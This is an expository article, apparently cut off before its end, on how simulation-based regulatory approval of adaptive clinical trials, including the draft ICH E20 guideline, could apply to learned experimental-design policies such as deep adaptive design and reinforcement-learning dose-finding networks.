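# Certifying learned experimental-design policies by simulation before deployment

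## What it means to approve an experiment by simulation

An adaptive design is an experiment whose later steps depend on its earlier results, by rules that the experimenters set in advance. The usual case in medicine is a trial with a planned halfway analysis. If the new drug already looks clearly better than the comparison treatment, the trial stops; otherwise it runs to full size. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration released for comment, covers only changes that the trial's protocol specifies beforehand, not amendments proposed after a surprising interim result.

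Adaptive designs can spare patients an inferior treatment and finish sooner, but they can also raise the chance of a wrong conclusion by an amount that is hard to derive mathematically. Regulators therefore accept some of these designs partly on the basis of simulation, in which statisticians run the planned trial many thousands of times on simulated patients and count how often it reaches the wrong conclusion. This procedure was developed for rules that people wrote and other people could read. Machine learning now produces neural networks that choose the next step of an experiment, and it is not obvious that the same procedure can be used to approve them.

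### The basic terms

A *design policy* is a rule that takes the history of an experiment (the designs chosen and the outcomes observed so far) and returns the next design. A hand-written policy for a trial to find a safe dose might treat patients in groups of three. If no one in a group has a serious side effect, the next group gets a higher dose. If one patient does, the next group gets the same dose, and if two or three do, it gets the next lower dose.

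A *Type I error* is concluding that there is an effect when there is none, such as concluding from a trial that an inert pill works. Researchers usually limit its probability to 5%. *Power* is the probability of detecting a real effect, so a trial with 80% power to detect a given benefit will miss it one time in five. Neither the 5% nor the 80% has much theory behind it. The textbook chapter *Error control* traces the 80% to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who proposed it in the hope that investigators would ignore it whenever they had reason to choose another value.

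A *nuisance parameter* is an unknown quantity that is not the target of the study but changes its error rates. Suppose a trial gives 200 patients a new drug and 200 the old one to test whether the new drug works better. The response rate on the old drug is a nuisance parameter. If the new drug raises the response rate by ten percentage points, a standard test has about 80% power when 10% of patients respond to the old drug, but only about 52% when 45% do, because yes-or-no outcomes vary most when the rate is near one half.

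Statisticians call such long-run properties of a design its *operating characteristics*. They are how often it errs, how much power it has, how many patients it uses on average and how many of them it harms. To estimate them, statisticians need a *simulator*, a model that generates artificial outcomes. The simplest is a weighted coin that comes up "died" a quarter of the time. They also need a *scenario*, a full set of assumptions for running the simulator. Granholm, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials*, recommend starting with a scenario in which the treatments do not differ. In their example, 25% of patients die in each of three treatment groups, and the results of the latest 200 patients are always pending. Declaring any treatment superior in that scenario is a Type I error.

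### A trial that looks twice

Suppose a trial plans to enrol 200 patients, half on a drug and half on a placebo, and the drug does nothing. The statisticians test for a difference at the 5% level after 100 patients. If the result is significant, they stop and announce that the drug works. If not, they enrol the other 100 and test all 200 at the 5% level.

Each test on its own has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the two tests used separate sets of patients, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance here is lower because the final test reuses the first 100 patients, and a trial that looked unremarkable halfway is less likely than a fresh one to look remarkable at the end. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, a page from an online toolkit for adaptive trials, gives the 9.75% figure when it explains why repeated analyses are dangerous, although such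 analyses also reuse earlier patients' data.

The correct sum is short enough to write out. Let Z₁ be the standardised difference between the groups at the halfway point, and let Z′ be the same quantity for the second hundred patients alone. When the drug does nothing, the two are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (very nearly, at this sample size). The final test uses everyone, and its statistic is

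Z₂ = (Z₁ + Z′) / √2,

which has a correlation of about 0.71 with Z₁. A test at the 5% level is significant when the statistic lies beyond 1.96 in either direction. The trial therefore errs with probability

P(|Z₁| > 1.96) + P(|Z₁| ≤ 1.96 and |Z₂| > 1.96) ≈ 0.050 + 0.033 = 0.083.

So the error rate is about 8.3%. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives the same case and rounds it to 8%.

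A simulator can produce the same answer without the theory of correlated bell curves. The program draws outcomes for 100 patients, using the same distribution for drug and placebo, and runs the test. If the test is significant, the program records a false positive and moves on to the next trial. If not, it draws another 100 patients, tests all 200, and records a false positive if that test is significant. After 100,000 such trials, it will have recorded about 8,300 false positives (8.3%), about 5,000 from the halfway test and 3,300 from the final one. An estimate from this many trials will fall within 0.2 percentage points of the true error rate about 95% of the time. With 1,000 trials, the margin would be about 1.7 points, too wide to distinguish this design from one with an error rate of 7%. This is why the FDA's draft mentions 100,000 or more repetitions for Type I error, while fewer may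 be enough for power.

The error rate rises with the number of unadjusted looks at the data. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount McPherson's warning to doctors that ten such looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* puts the rate at 25% for twenty looks and 37% for a hundred, and shows it approaching 100% as the number of looks grows without limit, so an experimenter who keeps looking will eventually get a significant result even when there is no effect.

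Using a stricter significance threshold at each look corrects this. According to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, another textbook chapter, testing at 2.94% both times brings the two-look trial's overall false-positive rate back to 5%. The chapter also simulates 10,000 ten-look trials of an ineffective treatment, and 19% of them produce a false positive at the usual threshold, compared with 5% at the corrected one.

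Simulation is convenient but not necessary for two looks, because a formula exists. It is necessary for more complex designs, such as the example trial in Granholm and colleagues' paper. That trial can enrol up to 10,000 patients and has up to 39 analyses, the first after 500 results and the rest at intervals of 250. At each analysis, the trial may drop a treatment, stop altogether, or change the probability that new patients get each treatment. No ready-made formula gives the error rate of this design, but the program that counts false positives hardly changes from the two-look case.

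### Policy, analysis and simulator

In the two-look trial, the same threshold determines whether to stop enrolling, which is a design decision, and whether to announce an effect, which is a question of inference. Distinguishing the two becomes important when the policy is learned.

A learned policy is a design policy produced by training, usually on simulated experiments, rather than written by hand. Deep adaptive design, for instance, trains a neural network to choose each next measurement so that the whole series is as informative as possible. In a clinical trial, a bad choice can poison a patient. In an automated laboratory, where a policy may set the next reaction mixture unsupervised, a bad choice can waste months of instrument time or lead to a false finding. Before deploying a policy, the people responsible therefore want to know how often it fails.

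*Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (Yuan, 2026) gives an unusually clear clinical example. The policy is a neural network that chooses doses in an early cancer trial meant to find the highest tolerable dose. Patients arrive in groups of three. After each group, the network receives the number of patients treated so far at each dose, the number who had a dose-limiting toxicity (a side effect severe enough to count against the dose), and some facts about the trial, such as its planned size. It then returns one of three instructions: go down a dose, stay, or go up.

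A fixed formula, not the network, chooses the recommended dose. After the last patient, it adjusts the observed toxicity rates so that they never fall as the dose rises, discards any dose whose adjusted rate is more than five points above the target, and picks the remaining dose whose adjusted rate is closest to the target. This formula is the analysis, and Yuan deliberately left it outside the network so that the clinical recommendation would not be a by-product of the training reward. The simulator draws a curve of toxicity against dose, then tosses a weighted coin for each patient to decide whether toxicity occurs. The network is given the results of the tosses but not the curve.

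Any of the three can be at fault while the other two are fine, and Yuan's results show how much each can matter.

Yuan trained some networks with a penalty for every toxicity and some without, and used the same final formula for both. With the penalty, simulated trials averaged 6.5 to 7.0 toxicities and ended with the right answer about 56% of the time. Without it, they averaged 9.1 to 9.8 toxicities and were right about 60% of the time, and roughly a third of the patients received a dose above the safe limit. Four conventional designs fell between the two, with 8.2 to 8.4 toxicities, and were right 59 to 60% of the time. Yuan does not claim to have beaten them. Both kinds of network do what their training rewarded, so whether the more aggressive kind is acceptable depends on a limit that somebody has to set from outside.

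Revising the final analysis formula raised the share of correct answers by about ten percentage points, and Yuan attributes most of the gain to a new rule for breaking ties between doses. The revision didn't change the dose any simulated patient received. The gain is about three times the gap between the penalised networks and the conventional designs, so anyone who compared two policies without holding the analysis fixed could easily mistake the worse policy for the better one.

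Of the three, the simulator is the hardest to check from the simulation results, because every number above comes from it. In Yuan's simulator, each toxicity appears before the next group of patients arrives. Real side effects can take longer, so a policy that raises the dose quickly after good early results could exceed the safe dose before the side effects appear. The limitations Yuan lists include this and the use of test scenarios from the same distribution as the training scenarios.

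FDA's draft describes a similar problem for Type I error. Some trials assign more new patients to whichever treatment has done better so far. If patients who enrol later are also healthier, for example because general care has improved, the treatment that received more of them will look better than it is. A simulator that assumes the patient population stays the same throughout the trial cannot reveal this error, however many trials it simulates.

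### What a certificate would be

Here, a *certificate* is a stated bound on named operating characteristics of one fixed policy over a stated set of scenarios. For a drug trial, the bound might be that, with a given policy and analysis, the probability of a false positive is at most 5% whenever the response rate in the control group is between 10% and 40% and does not change during the trial.

In this definition, "named" means that a certificate covers only the property it names, so a bound on false positives does not cover toxicity. "One fixed policy" means one exact set of network weights, not the training procedure that produced them. Yuan trained the same network with the same settings from five random starting points, and the share of correct answers ranged from about 54% to 58%. A certificate for one of the five would not apply to the others.

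A claim about a set of scenarios requires more than a simulation directly provides. A hundred thousand trials at a control response rate of 25% give a good estimate of the error rate at 25%, but they do not by themselves bound it at 26% or any other rate that was not simulated. FDA's draft acknowledges that it is impossible to simulate every combination of nuisance parameters, even for the simplest trials, so it expects additional justification from sponsors who rely on simulation. However, *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (2022) shows that simulations can be the basis of a valid mathematical proof of Type I error control, a result the paper describes as surprising.

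The counting works the same way when the policy is a trained network. The simulator still passes a history to the policy, records its choice and draws the next outcome. But a reviewer may lose the chance to reason from the rule itself, because a network's weights offer no starting point comparable to the two-look trial's threshold. That trial stops early only when one number passes 1.96, and a reviewer can use this to argue where in a range of scenarios the worst error must lie. In its draft, FDA invites arguments of this kind when a sponsor has to show that the simulated scenarios are close enough together.

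No regulator appears to have certified a learned design policy this way. It is therefore still unsettled which parts of the trial procedure work when the rule is a trained network, and what could replace the parts that do not.

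## What drug regulators require when a trial is approved on simulations

Regulators have set out how a sponsor, the company or institution responsible for a trial, should use simulation to justify an adaptive design. E20, a draft guideline that FDA released for comment, covers this in detail. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators, including FDA, and industry bodies agree on common guidelines. ICH endorsed the draft on 25 June 2025.

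FDA had finalised its own guidance on adaptive designs in November 2019. On Biostatistics' *ICH E20 "Adaptive Designs For Clinical Trials" and FDA Guidance* (2025) compares it with the draft E20 guideline. Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, a trade-press report on the 2019 guidance, highlighted its added detail on Bayesian designs and the freedom it gives a trial's monitoring committee to depart from the planned algorithm. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had separate advice. Rantell, Koch and Bretz (2025), writing for the group that wrote E20 in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*, described the earlier European and American documents as not fully harmonised.

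Those regional documents remain in force until ICH agrees on a final text of E20, which was probably still a draft in early December 2026. European comments on the draft were due by 30 November 2025 (GMP Compliance, *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials*, 2025). The ICH Assembly, which adopts final guidelines, met in June 2026 and finalised only an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). It met again in Prague on 17 and 18 November. A notice on GMP Publishing's *ICH* news page reports that the Assembly adopted a guideline on stability testing there, "among other things". The notice does not mention E20, but it isn't a full list of decisions.

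### From a question to a report

Under FDA's draft, the sponsor first states what it wants to learn from the simulations and which decisions depend on the results. It then chooses several designs to compare. One should be a benchmark whose behaviour statisticians already understand, such as a trial with no adaptations or one with a few planned looks at the data. Comparing the other designs with the benchmark shows the benefit of their extra complexity. The benchmark also helps check the program, because code that fails to reproduce the known error rate of a simple trial contains a mistake.

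Berry Consultants (2025), a statistics firm that works on adaptive trials, agrees that sponsors should simulate many candidate designs while planning. It objects to submitting results for rejected designs that are as complex as the chosen one, because the selection can take months and often depends on the sponsor's costs and competitors. This objection seems fair for hand-written designs but is less convincing for trained policies. A developer who trains fifty networks and submits the one with the best simulated results may have picked the one that best exploits quirks of the simulator, and a reviewer who isn't told about the other forty-nine has no reason to suspect this.

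The operating characteristics listed in FDA's draft include Type I error, power, the expected number of patients and the expected duration. The list also includes three measures of how well the trial estimates the size of the effect: bias, mean squared error (which combines bias with random scatter) and how often the confidence interval contains the true value. These are needed because trials that stop early tend to do so after unusually good results, and so tend to overstate the benefit. Averages alone may not be enough either. For example, a trial that stops at 100 patients half the time and at 200 otherwise has an average size of 150, though it never stops at 150.

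That list includes no measure of harm to patients. Researchers at the MRC Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge want sponsors to also justify adaptive designs with patient-centred measures, such as how many people receive the inferior treatment. The draft uses the word "participant" dozens of times, although the researchers write that it is virtually absent. Leaving out harm would matter for a learned policy, because Yuan's two kinds of dose-finding network differed far more in how many simulated patients they harmed than in how often they found the right dose.

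The sponsor then sets the scenarios, usually as a grid of assumed values. FDA's draft requires the sponsor to justify that the grid covers everything clinically plausible, based on earlier trials, publications and expert opinion, and that its points are close enough together to miss nothing important between them. The number of scenarios multiplies quickly. Seven control response rates, three enrolment speeds and three drop-out rates make 63 scenarios, or 6.3 million simulated trials at the 100,000 per scenario that the draft suggests for Type I error.

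About 10,000 simulated trials are usually enough to estimate power, since they put an estimate of 80% within about 0.8 percentage points of the true value. The sponsor also has to describe the model that generates the patients, which may be as simple as a bell curve fitted to earlier results. It must record the random-number generator's starting number, called the seed, so that a reviewer can reproduce the runs.

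The sponsor submits all this in a report before the trial starts. The left-hand column below lists the eleven items in FDA's draft. The right-hand column illustrates them with the trial whose data are analyzed after 100 and 200 patients.

| Item in the report | What it might contain for the two-look trial |
|---|---|
| 1. Key questions | Does stopping early keep false positives at 5%, and how many patients does it spare? |
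| 2. Designs and analyses compared | Two tests at the 2.94% level; as benchmark, one test after 200 patients |
| 3. Operating characteristics | False-positive rate, power, average size, bias of the estimated effect |
| 4. Existing knowledge behind the scenarios | Placebo response rates in earlier trials |
| 5. Parameter settings, with a clinical case that they cover the plausible range | Placebo response from 10% to 40%, and why a higher rate is not credible |
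| 6. Data-generating process and number of repetitions | A weighted coin for each patient; 100,000 trials per scenario without an effect, 10,000 per scenario with one |
| 7. Software, with the code if it is custom-made | A commented script, an example call and the starting seed |
| 8. Results and conclusions | Error rate and power in each scenario, preferably in interactive graphs |
| 9. Examples of single simulated trials | One that stops at 100 patients, and one that continues and finds nothing |
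| 10. Limits on interpretation | Earlier trials enrolled few patients over 75 |
| 11. Clinical discussion of how far the results answer the questions | Whether a trial stopped at 100 patients would reveal enough about side effects |

The ninth item, example trials, may matter more for a neural network than for a hand-written rule. The protocol already states a hand-written rule in full, and the examples help a reviewer picture it. When the rule is a neural network, the examples may be the most readable account of it that the reviewer gets, but a handful of them covers very few of the possible trial histories.

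### Why a simulated error rate needs more justification

A sponsor who uses simulations to show that a trial design controls its error rate must justify the design more fully than one who can prove it, because simulations cannot cover every value of the nuisance parameters, such as the placebo response rate. Suppose ten patients receive an inert drug and ten a placebo, and statisticians compare the response rates with the standard large-sample test at the 5% level. The exact false-positive rate is 0.9% when 10% of patients respond, 3.7% when 30% do and 4.2% when half do. This trial stays under 5%, but a sponsor who simulated only the 10% response rate would report less than a quarter of the false-positive rate that applies when half of patients respond.

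In its draft, FDA calls this gap "additional uncertainty", and Berry Consultants replies that it "may or may not exist". For many designs, statisticians know whether raising each nuisance parameter raises or lowers the error rate, so they can find the worst case and simulate it. In the twenty-patient trial, the error rate rises as the response rate approaches one half. If nobody believes that more than 40% of patients will respond, a single calculation at 40% gives the worst-case error rate, 4.0%. The firm therefore wants FDA to ask for extra justification only where extra uncertainty exists.

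The FDA's drafters and Berry Consultants disagree only about the default. The drafters already accept an argument of this kind, that the error rate moves steadily in one direction, as a reason to consider a grid fine enough. But under the FDA text, every design that relies on simulation for its error rate is suspect from the start, while Berry Consultants wants regulators to establish a reason for suspicion first.

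The drafters' default is better for a trained network. The firm's argument is sound for the designs it has in mind, but it depends on knowledge of the rule, which the developer of a learned policy often won't have. That developer would need either a mathematical bound on what happens between the grid points or a final test that stays valid whatever the policy does.

Other critics object that sponsors have to do more to justify an adaptive design than a conventional one. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports this complaint from drug companies and European industry groups, though they praised the draft overall. The MRC Biostatistics Unit makes the same complaint and proposes that sponsors of conventional trials explain why they did not adapt, at least where much is uncertain at the outset. Its researchers also dislike the phrase "well-understood"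 for benchmark designs. They think similar wording in an earlier FDA draft split adaptive designs into two classes and unintentionally penalised the "less well-understood" one.

These critics have a strong case on power. A conventional trial planned around the wrong control response rate can lose much of its power, and it includes no planned check for the error. The unequal treatment is easier to defend on false positives, since statisticians have long had tests with known error rates for trials that do not adapt. A policy that people cannot interpret would be among the least "well-understood" designs.

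### Bayesian designs and borrowed evidence

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what people believe before the trial, and update it with the trial's data. When Bayesian calculations are used only to choose the adaptations and a conventional test determines the trial's conclusion, FDA's draft sets the same expectations as for any other adaptive design, including control of Type I error. A learned policy would resemble this case if it chose the next step and a separate conventional test determined the conclusion.

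Controlling false positives is harder when the prior includes evidence from outside the trial. Suppose an earlier trial, a quarter the size of the new one, found a benefit 1.5 standard errors above zero, which is promising but not significant. The statisticians pool the two trials and require the pooled result to pass 1.96 standard errors, the usual one-sided 2.5% threshold. If the drug has no effect, about 7.5% of new trials will end in a false positive. To get back to 2.5%, the statisticians would have to raise the threshold for the pooled result to about 2.42 standard errors. The new trial would then have to pass 1.96 on its own, so the earlier trial would contribute nothing.

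Berry Consultants argues against strict error control in trials that borrow data. The firm says borrowing relevant data is like starting the trial with some patients already in it, so a higher simulated error rate reflects the value of the borrowed information. It wants sponsors to calculate the rate and regulators to decide case by case what is acceptable. It also objects that the draft treats Bayesian methods mainly as a way to borrow data, when most Bayesian adaptive trials use priors that carry little information.

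The argument holds only if the earlier patients were like the new ones; otherwise, the extra false positives are ordinary mistakes. In its draft, FDA therefore asks sponsors to simulate trials in which the prior and the new data conflict, and to evaluate the new data without borrowing. Regulators have not agreed on how high a simulated error rate may go. A footnote describes the section on Bayesian methods as "not fully harmonized", and in mid-2026 EMA's guideline page, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, still invited further examples of their use.

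### What approval needs besides simulation

To get a trial approved, the sponsor has to provide more than a simulation report. It also has to fix the design in a protocol before the trial begins, including the number and timing of the interim analyses and the rule for each adaptation, such as the formula that turns an interim result into a new sample size. FDA's draft also says that sponsors should generally limit the number and complexity of adaptations in confirmatory trials, the late-stage trials meant to establish that a treatment works. This could be a bigger problem for learned policies than any demand about simulation, because a network that makes a new choice after every few patients makes many complex adaptations. Berry Consultants wants FDA to replace this sentence with a requirement that the complexity suit the trial, because no number of analyses is too many in every context.

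The drafters also discourage deterministic rules for assigning patients to treatments, such as repeating a treatment after a success and switching after a failure. Staff who can predict the next assignment may, even unconsciously, choose which patient to enrol based on it. A trained network that always returns the same treatment for the same history is one of these rules. The MRC Biostatistics Unit points out that permuted blocks, the most common method of randomisation, also make many assignments predictable, and that the draft doesn't mention this. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the network's assignments are still predictable. A developer could avoid the problem by having the network return probabilities and using them to assign treatments at random.

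Early exploratory trials are allowed more flexibility because later trials will check their findings. FDA's draft allows their protocols to describe general principles of adaptation without the specific rule. It gives the example of dose escalation, where doctors weigh a model's recommendation against other emerging information. Yuan's dose-finding networks would fit this category. An early dose-finding study looks like the easier place to start using a learned policy in a regulated drug trial. However, the policy would only advise doctors, so a simulation of the network acting alone would not represent the actual trial.

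The same difficulty arises in confirmatory trials through the monitoring committee, the independent experts who see interim results that the sponsor does not. The committee protects patients, and in an adaptive trial it also recommends whether to make the planned changes. Suppose two doses work equally well at the interim analysis, but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. A rule based only on efficacy might still pick the higher dose, and the committee should be free to overrule it. The FDA therefore prefers statistical methods that stay valid when the committee departs from the rule. If a method is valid only when the rule is followed exactly, the protocol has to emphasize this.

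A simulated error rate usually applies only to the rule as programmed, because the sponsor has not simulated trials in which people overrule the program. Berry Consultants counts 25 uses of the word "anticipated", mostly in passages that treat the planned rules as flexible, and objects that this leaves unclear whether a design is fixed at all. It wants the committee to act as a safety check, interrupting the rule only when necessary and letting routine updates to randomisation proceed without review. The MRC Biostatistics Unit suggests simulating departures from the rule too. This is sensible but limited, because someone must first specify when the committee would intervene, and the most important interventions are responses to events nobody foresaw.

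Regulators also require that interim results be kept from the people running the trial. If they learn that the treatment is doing badly, they may recruit different patients or lose interest, and no statistical adjustment can correct for this. An adaptation can itself reveal the result, because anyone who knows the sample size formula and sees the new size can work backwards to the interim effect. FDA's draft lets sponsors put such details in a restricted-access document instead of the protocol. A learned policy's network weights would need the same protection, since anyone with a copy could run the policy on invented trial histories until it returned the choice they had just observed.

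Regulators examine the simulations again when the sponsor applies to market the drug after the trial, because they can then compare the assumptions with what happened. Under FDA's draft, the application includes the actual number and timing of the interim analyses, any notable change in the kinds of patients enrolled or in how many dropped out, and whether the trial followed its adaptation rules. It also includes the minutes of the committee's closed meetings and the results of any audits. Reviewers will see, for example, if 45% of control patients responded when the simulations covered response rates only up to 40%.

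For a software-driven policy, they would also need to establish that the program that ran the trial was the one the sponsor had simulated. A commenter in EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline* asks for clearer expectations on this kind of record, covering validation of digital systems, version control and auditability.

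## Defining and freezing the learned policy

A developer who wants to show that an experiment runs the same program that was simulated needs a complete description of that program. If the program is a hand-written rule, the protocol contains this description. A trained policy is a file of numbers and the code that uses them, and the numbers come from a training process whose goal differs from a regulator's.

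### How deep adaptive design trains a policy

Adam Foster and colleagues introduced deep adaptive design in 2021, largely to save time during the experiment. After every result, older methods work out what the data imply about the unknown quantity and then search for the most informative next measurement, which can take longer than the experiment allows. Deep adaptive design does the heavy computing beforehand by training a neural network that then returns each design almost instantly.

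A standard test problem has two hidden sources on a flat surface, each giving off a signal that fades with distance. The policy chooses where to measure the combined signal, receives a noisy reading and chooses again. Training repeats four steps:

1. The computer draws positions for the two sources from the prior.
2. It simulates a whole experiment. The network receives an empty history and returns a place to measure, the simulator generates a reading there, and the network receives the reading and returns the next place, until all T measurements are complete.
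3. It scores the finished history by how well the readings identify the sources.
4. It calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would have changed the score, and moves every weight slightly in the better direction.

The score estimates the *expected information gain*, the amount by which the experiment narrows down the unknown quantity on average:

I(π) = E[ log p(h | θ, π) − log p(h | π) ]

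Here π is the policy, θ is the unknown quantity (the source positions) and h is the full history after T steps. The first term is the log-probability of the history given the true positions. The second is the log of the history's average probability over positions in the prior. The difference is large when the readings fit the true positions much better than a typical guess. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and ruling out half of a set of equally likely possibilities gains 0.69 nats.

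Because the score covers all T steps, training can favour a measurement that reveals little by itself but makes later ones more informative. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which reviews methods for adaptive experiments on human participants, describes this as an advantage over methods that pick only the best next step.

The averaged term is the hard one to compute, since it involves every possible pair of positions. Foster and colleagues replaced it with a sample. Besides the true value θ₀ that generated the history, the computer draws L other values from the prior and calculates how probable the same history would have been under each:

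S(π, L) = E[ log ( p(h | θ₀, π) / A ) ], where A = [ p(h | θ₀, π) + p(h | θ₁, π) + … + p(h | θ_L, π) ] / (L + 1)

This score is a lower bound on the true information gain. It is also at most log(L + 1). The sum inside A includes the true value's own term, and the other terms can't be negative, so the ratio is at most L + 1.

Suppose a source is hidden in one of 1,000 equally likely cells. A policy that always finds the right cell gains log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, while one that only narrows the search to ten cells gains 4.6. With nine extra draws, the score cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30, and the two policies score about 2.30 and 2.24. The scores are close because so few draws rarely land near the true cell, so even the less precise policy can rule out nearly all of them. With 999 extra draws, the scores are about 6.3 and 4.6, which clearly separates the two policies.

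The ceiling affects real training runs. In *TestBED*, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) trained deep adaptive design on the source-finding problem with 2,000 extra draws, which puts the ceiling at 7.6 nats. Two networks with different architectures came close to it within the first hour of a twelve-hour run. When the researchers measured the finished policies with a billion extra draws, one architecture had gained about 14.3 nats and the other at least 15.4, a difference the training score could not register. In separate three-hour runs, raising the number of extra draws from 256 to 4,096 improved the policy from 12.6 to 14.6 nats, even though it left time for fewer updates. So a reviewer shouldn't accept a training score even as evidence of how much information a policy collects.

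*Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on the source-finding problem with ten measurements. Random measurement points gained at least 4.8 nats of information, an optimised set of fixed points 5.5, and deep adaptive design 8.0. An older method that re-optimised after every result gained 4.6, probably because it approximated the remaining uncertainty badly. It also took about 38 minutes of computing, compared with 0.007 seconds for deep adaptive design's network.

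### Simulators without a formula

The score above requires a *likelihood*, a formula for the probability of each outcome given the unknown quantity and the design. Many simulators don't have one. A program that steps an epidemic forward in small random increments can produce the number of people infected on day 20, but nobody can write down the probability of that number. The 2021 method also assumes that each result depends only on the unknown quantity and the current design. This is false for an epidemic, because today's infections depend on yesterday's.

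Ivanova and colleagues removed both requirements by training a second network, called a critic, alongside the policy. The critic takes a complete history and a candidate value of the unknown quantity, and returns a number that replaces the log-likelihood in the score. Training raises this number for the value that generated the history and lowers it for other values. One version of the method keeps the log(L + 1) ceiling, while another has no ceiling but gives noisier estimates.

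On the source-finding problem, the critic-based policy performed almost as well without the formula, gaining at least 7.7 nats. In an epidemic model where the original method cannot run, the critic-based policy chose when to make five counts of infected people and gained about 3.9 nats, compared with 3.8 for optimised fixed times and 2.7 for equally spaced ones. The epidemic figures are less certain because measuring the gain also relies on a critic.

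Ivanova and colleagues' drug example is closer to what a medical reviewer would see. Five patients take a drug one after another, and each gives one blood sample within 24 hours. The policy has no data at first, so it always samples the first patient at the same time. If the result suggests that the body clears the drug quickly, the policy samples the second patient much earlier than it otherwise would. It samples the last two patients about 15 to 30 minutes after the dose, when the drug's concentration is rising fast, to measure how quickly the body absorbs it. A pharmacologist could follow this reasoning, although Ivanova and colleagues inferred it from the policy's choices rather than from its weights.

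The critic-based method still needs a simulator that can calculate how a small change in the design would change the outcome. Lim, Novoseller and colleagues (2022) removed this requirement in *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* by using reinforcement learning, which trains a network on rewards from simulated experiments. This matters for certification because many laboratories' simulators are old programs that cannot do that calculation.

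### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Later methods changed both the policy and how developers train it. The original network is deterministic, so the same history always produces the same design. In *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), the network returns a probability distribution and the computer draws the next design from it. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a language model as the policy. *JADAI* (2025) trains three networks together: the policy, a network that summarises the history, and a network that infers the unknown quantity from the data.

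*Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu, 2026) extended the training score to problems with nuisance parameters. In a simulated bioreactor, the resulting policy reduced the error of the final estimates by about 30% compared with the best fixed design. On an electric motor, the policy chose each step in 24 microseconds, about 300 times faster than a method that recalculates during the experiment. Nobody can review decisions made at that speed, so any safeguard has to be part of the software from the start.

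The advantage of learned policies over simple designs depends heavily on the problem. Kerrigan and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison so far, with eight tasks and twelve hours of training for every method. No method was best on every task, and designs fixed in advance did well on several. A developer seeking approval should therefore include a well-tuned fixed design among the benchmarks that FDA's draft asks for. If the fixed design does nearly as well as the learned policy, the developer has little reason to certify a network, which is harder.

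### Average information and worst-case error

A regulator wants to know how often an experiment could reach a false conclusion, and how many people it could harm, in the worst plausible scenario. Expected information gain doesn't measure either of these.

Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) show in *Action-BED* that a policy can collect more information than another and still have a larger mean squared error. Their method trains the design policy together with a second network that makes the final decision, and scores the pair by the loss from that decision. On a source-finding problem with 30 measurements, they trained one pair to minimise the squared error of the estimated positions and another with a loss that gives extra weight to reducing errors that are already small. The second policy collected at least 17.1 nats of information, compared with at most about 12.8 for the first, but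 its mean squared error was five times as large. Its typical estimates were more accurate, but its worst ones were further off.

Logarithmic scores reward halving an error about equally, whether it starts at one metre or one millimetre. This encourages a policy to make up for an occasional gross failure by being extremely precise the rest of the time, even though that precision doesn't help the patients in the failed trial.

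Averaging over the prior can hide failures too. A policy that gains 3.0 nats in 95% of the cases drawn from the prior and nothing in the other 5% averages 2.85 nats, so training would select it over a policy that gains 2.8 nats in every case. If the 5% are patients with kidney disease, a reviewer would probably prefer the second policy.

Training may never simulate a drug with no effect, which is the scenario that matters most for Type I error. If the developer draws each simulated drug's effect from a bell curve centred on a small benefit, the probability of drawing exactly zero is zero. Training does simulate nearly inert drugs, but the score does not count false claims of success. The certifier therefore has to simulate the inert drug separately.

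The score also excludes harm unless developers add it. A dose that poisons a patient can be very informative about toxicity. Developers can subtract a penalty for each injury, as Yuan did in some of the dose-finding networks, or replace information with a loss, as Rossa and colleagues did. Both changes bring training closer to what the regulator wants, but the training objective is still an average over the prior, so a policy could keep its average number of injuries low and still injure many people in one rare type of trial.

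*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a limited form of worst-case training. It sets up a game in which an opponent may alter the experimenter's model to make the experiment less informative. The altered model must stay within a stated Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Without this limit, the opponent could make the outcomes unrelated to the unknown quantity, and the experiment would provide no information about it. The method looks for designs that remain informative under the worst permitted alteration.

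This is closer to how a certifier thinks, and the paper derives high-probability guarantees, but they cover information rather than false positives or injuries. The method also draws designs from a probability distribution set in advance, rather than using a network that takes the history as input. The experimenter still has to decide how large a distance to allow, which means judging how wrong the model could be.

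Developers can train on whatever score produces good policies, but a certifier needs evidence from tests of the finished policy that count the errors and harms the regulator cares about.

### What has to stay fixed

A test applies to the deployed policy only if nothing that affects the policy's choices or conclusions has changed since the test. The factors that must stay the same include the weights, the input encoding, whether choices are random, the allowed actions, the stopping rule, the final analysis, the software version and the response to missing or late data.

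The weights are the easiest part of the policy to freeze. The developer can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. The record also has to include the numerical precision, because rounding the weights to fit a smaller computer produces a slightly different policy. A small difference can grow during an adaptive experiment, since a different early choice leads to different data and then different later choices.

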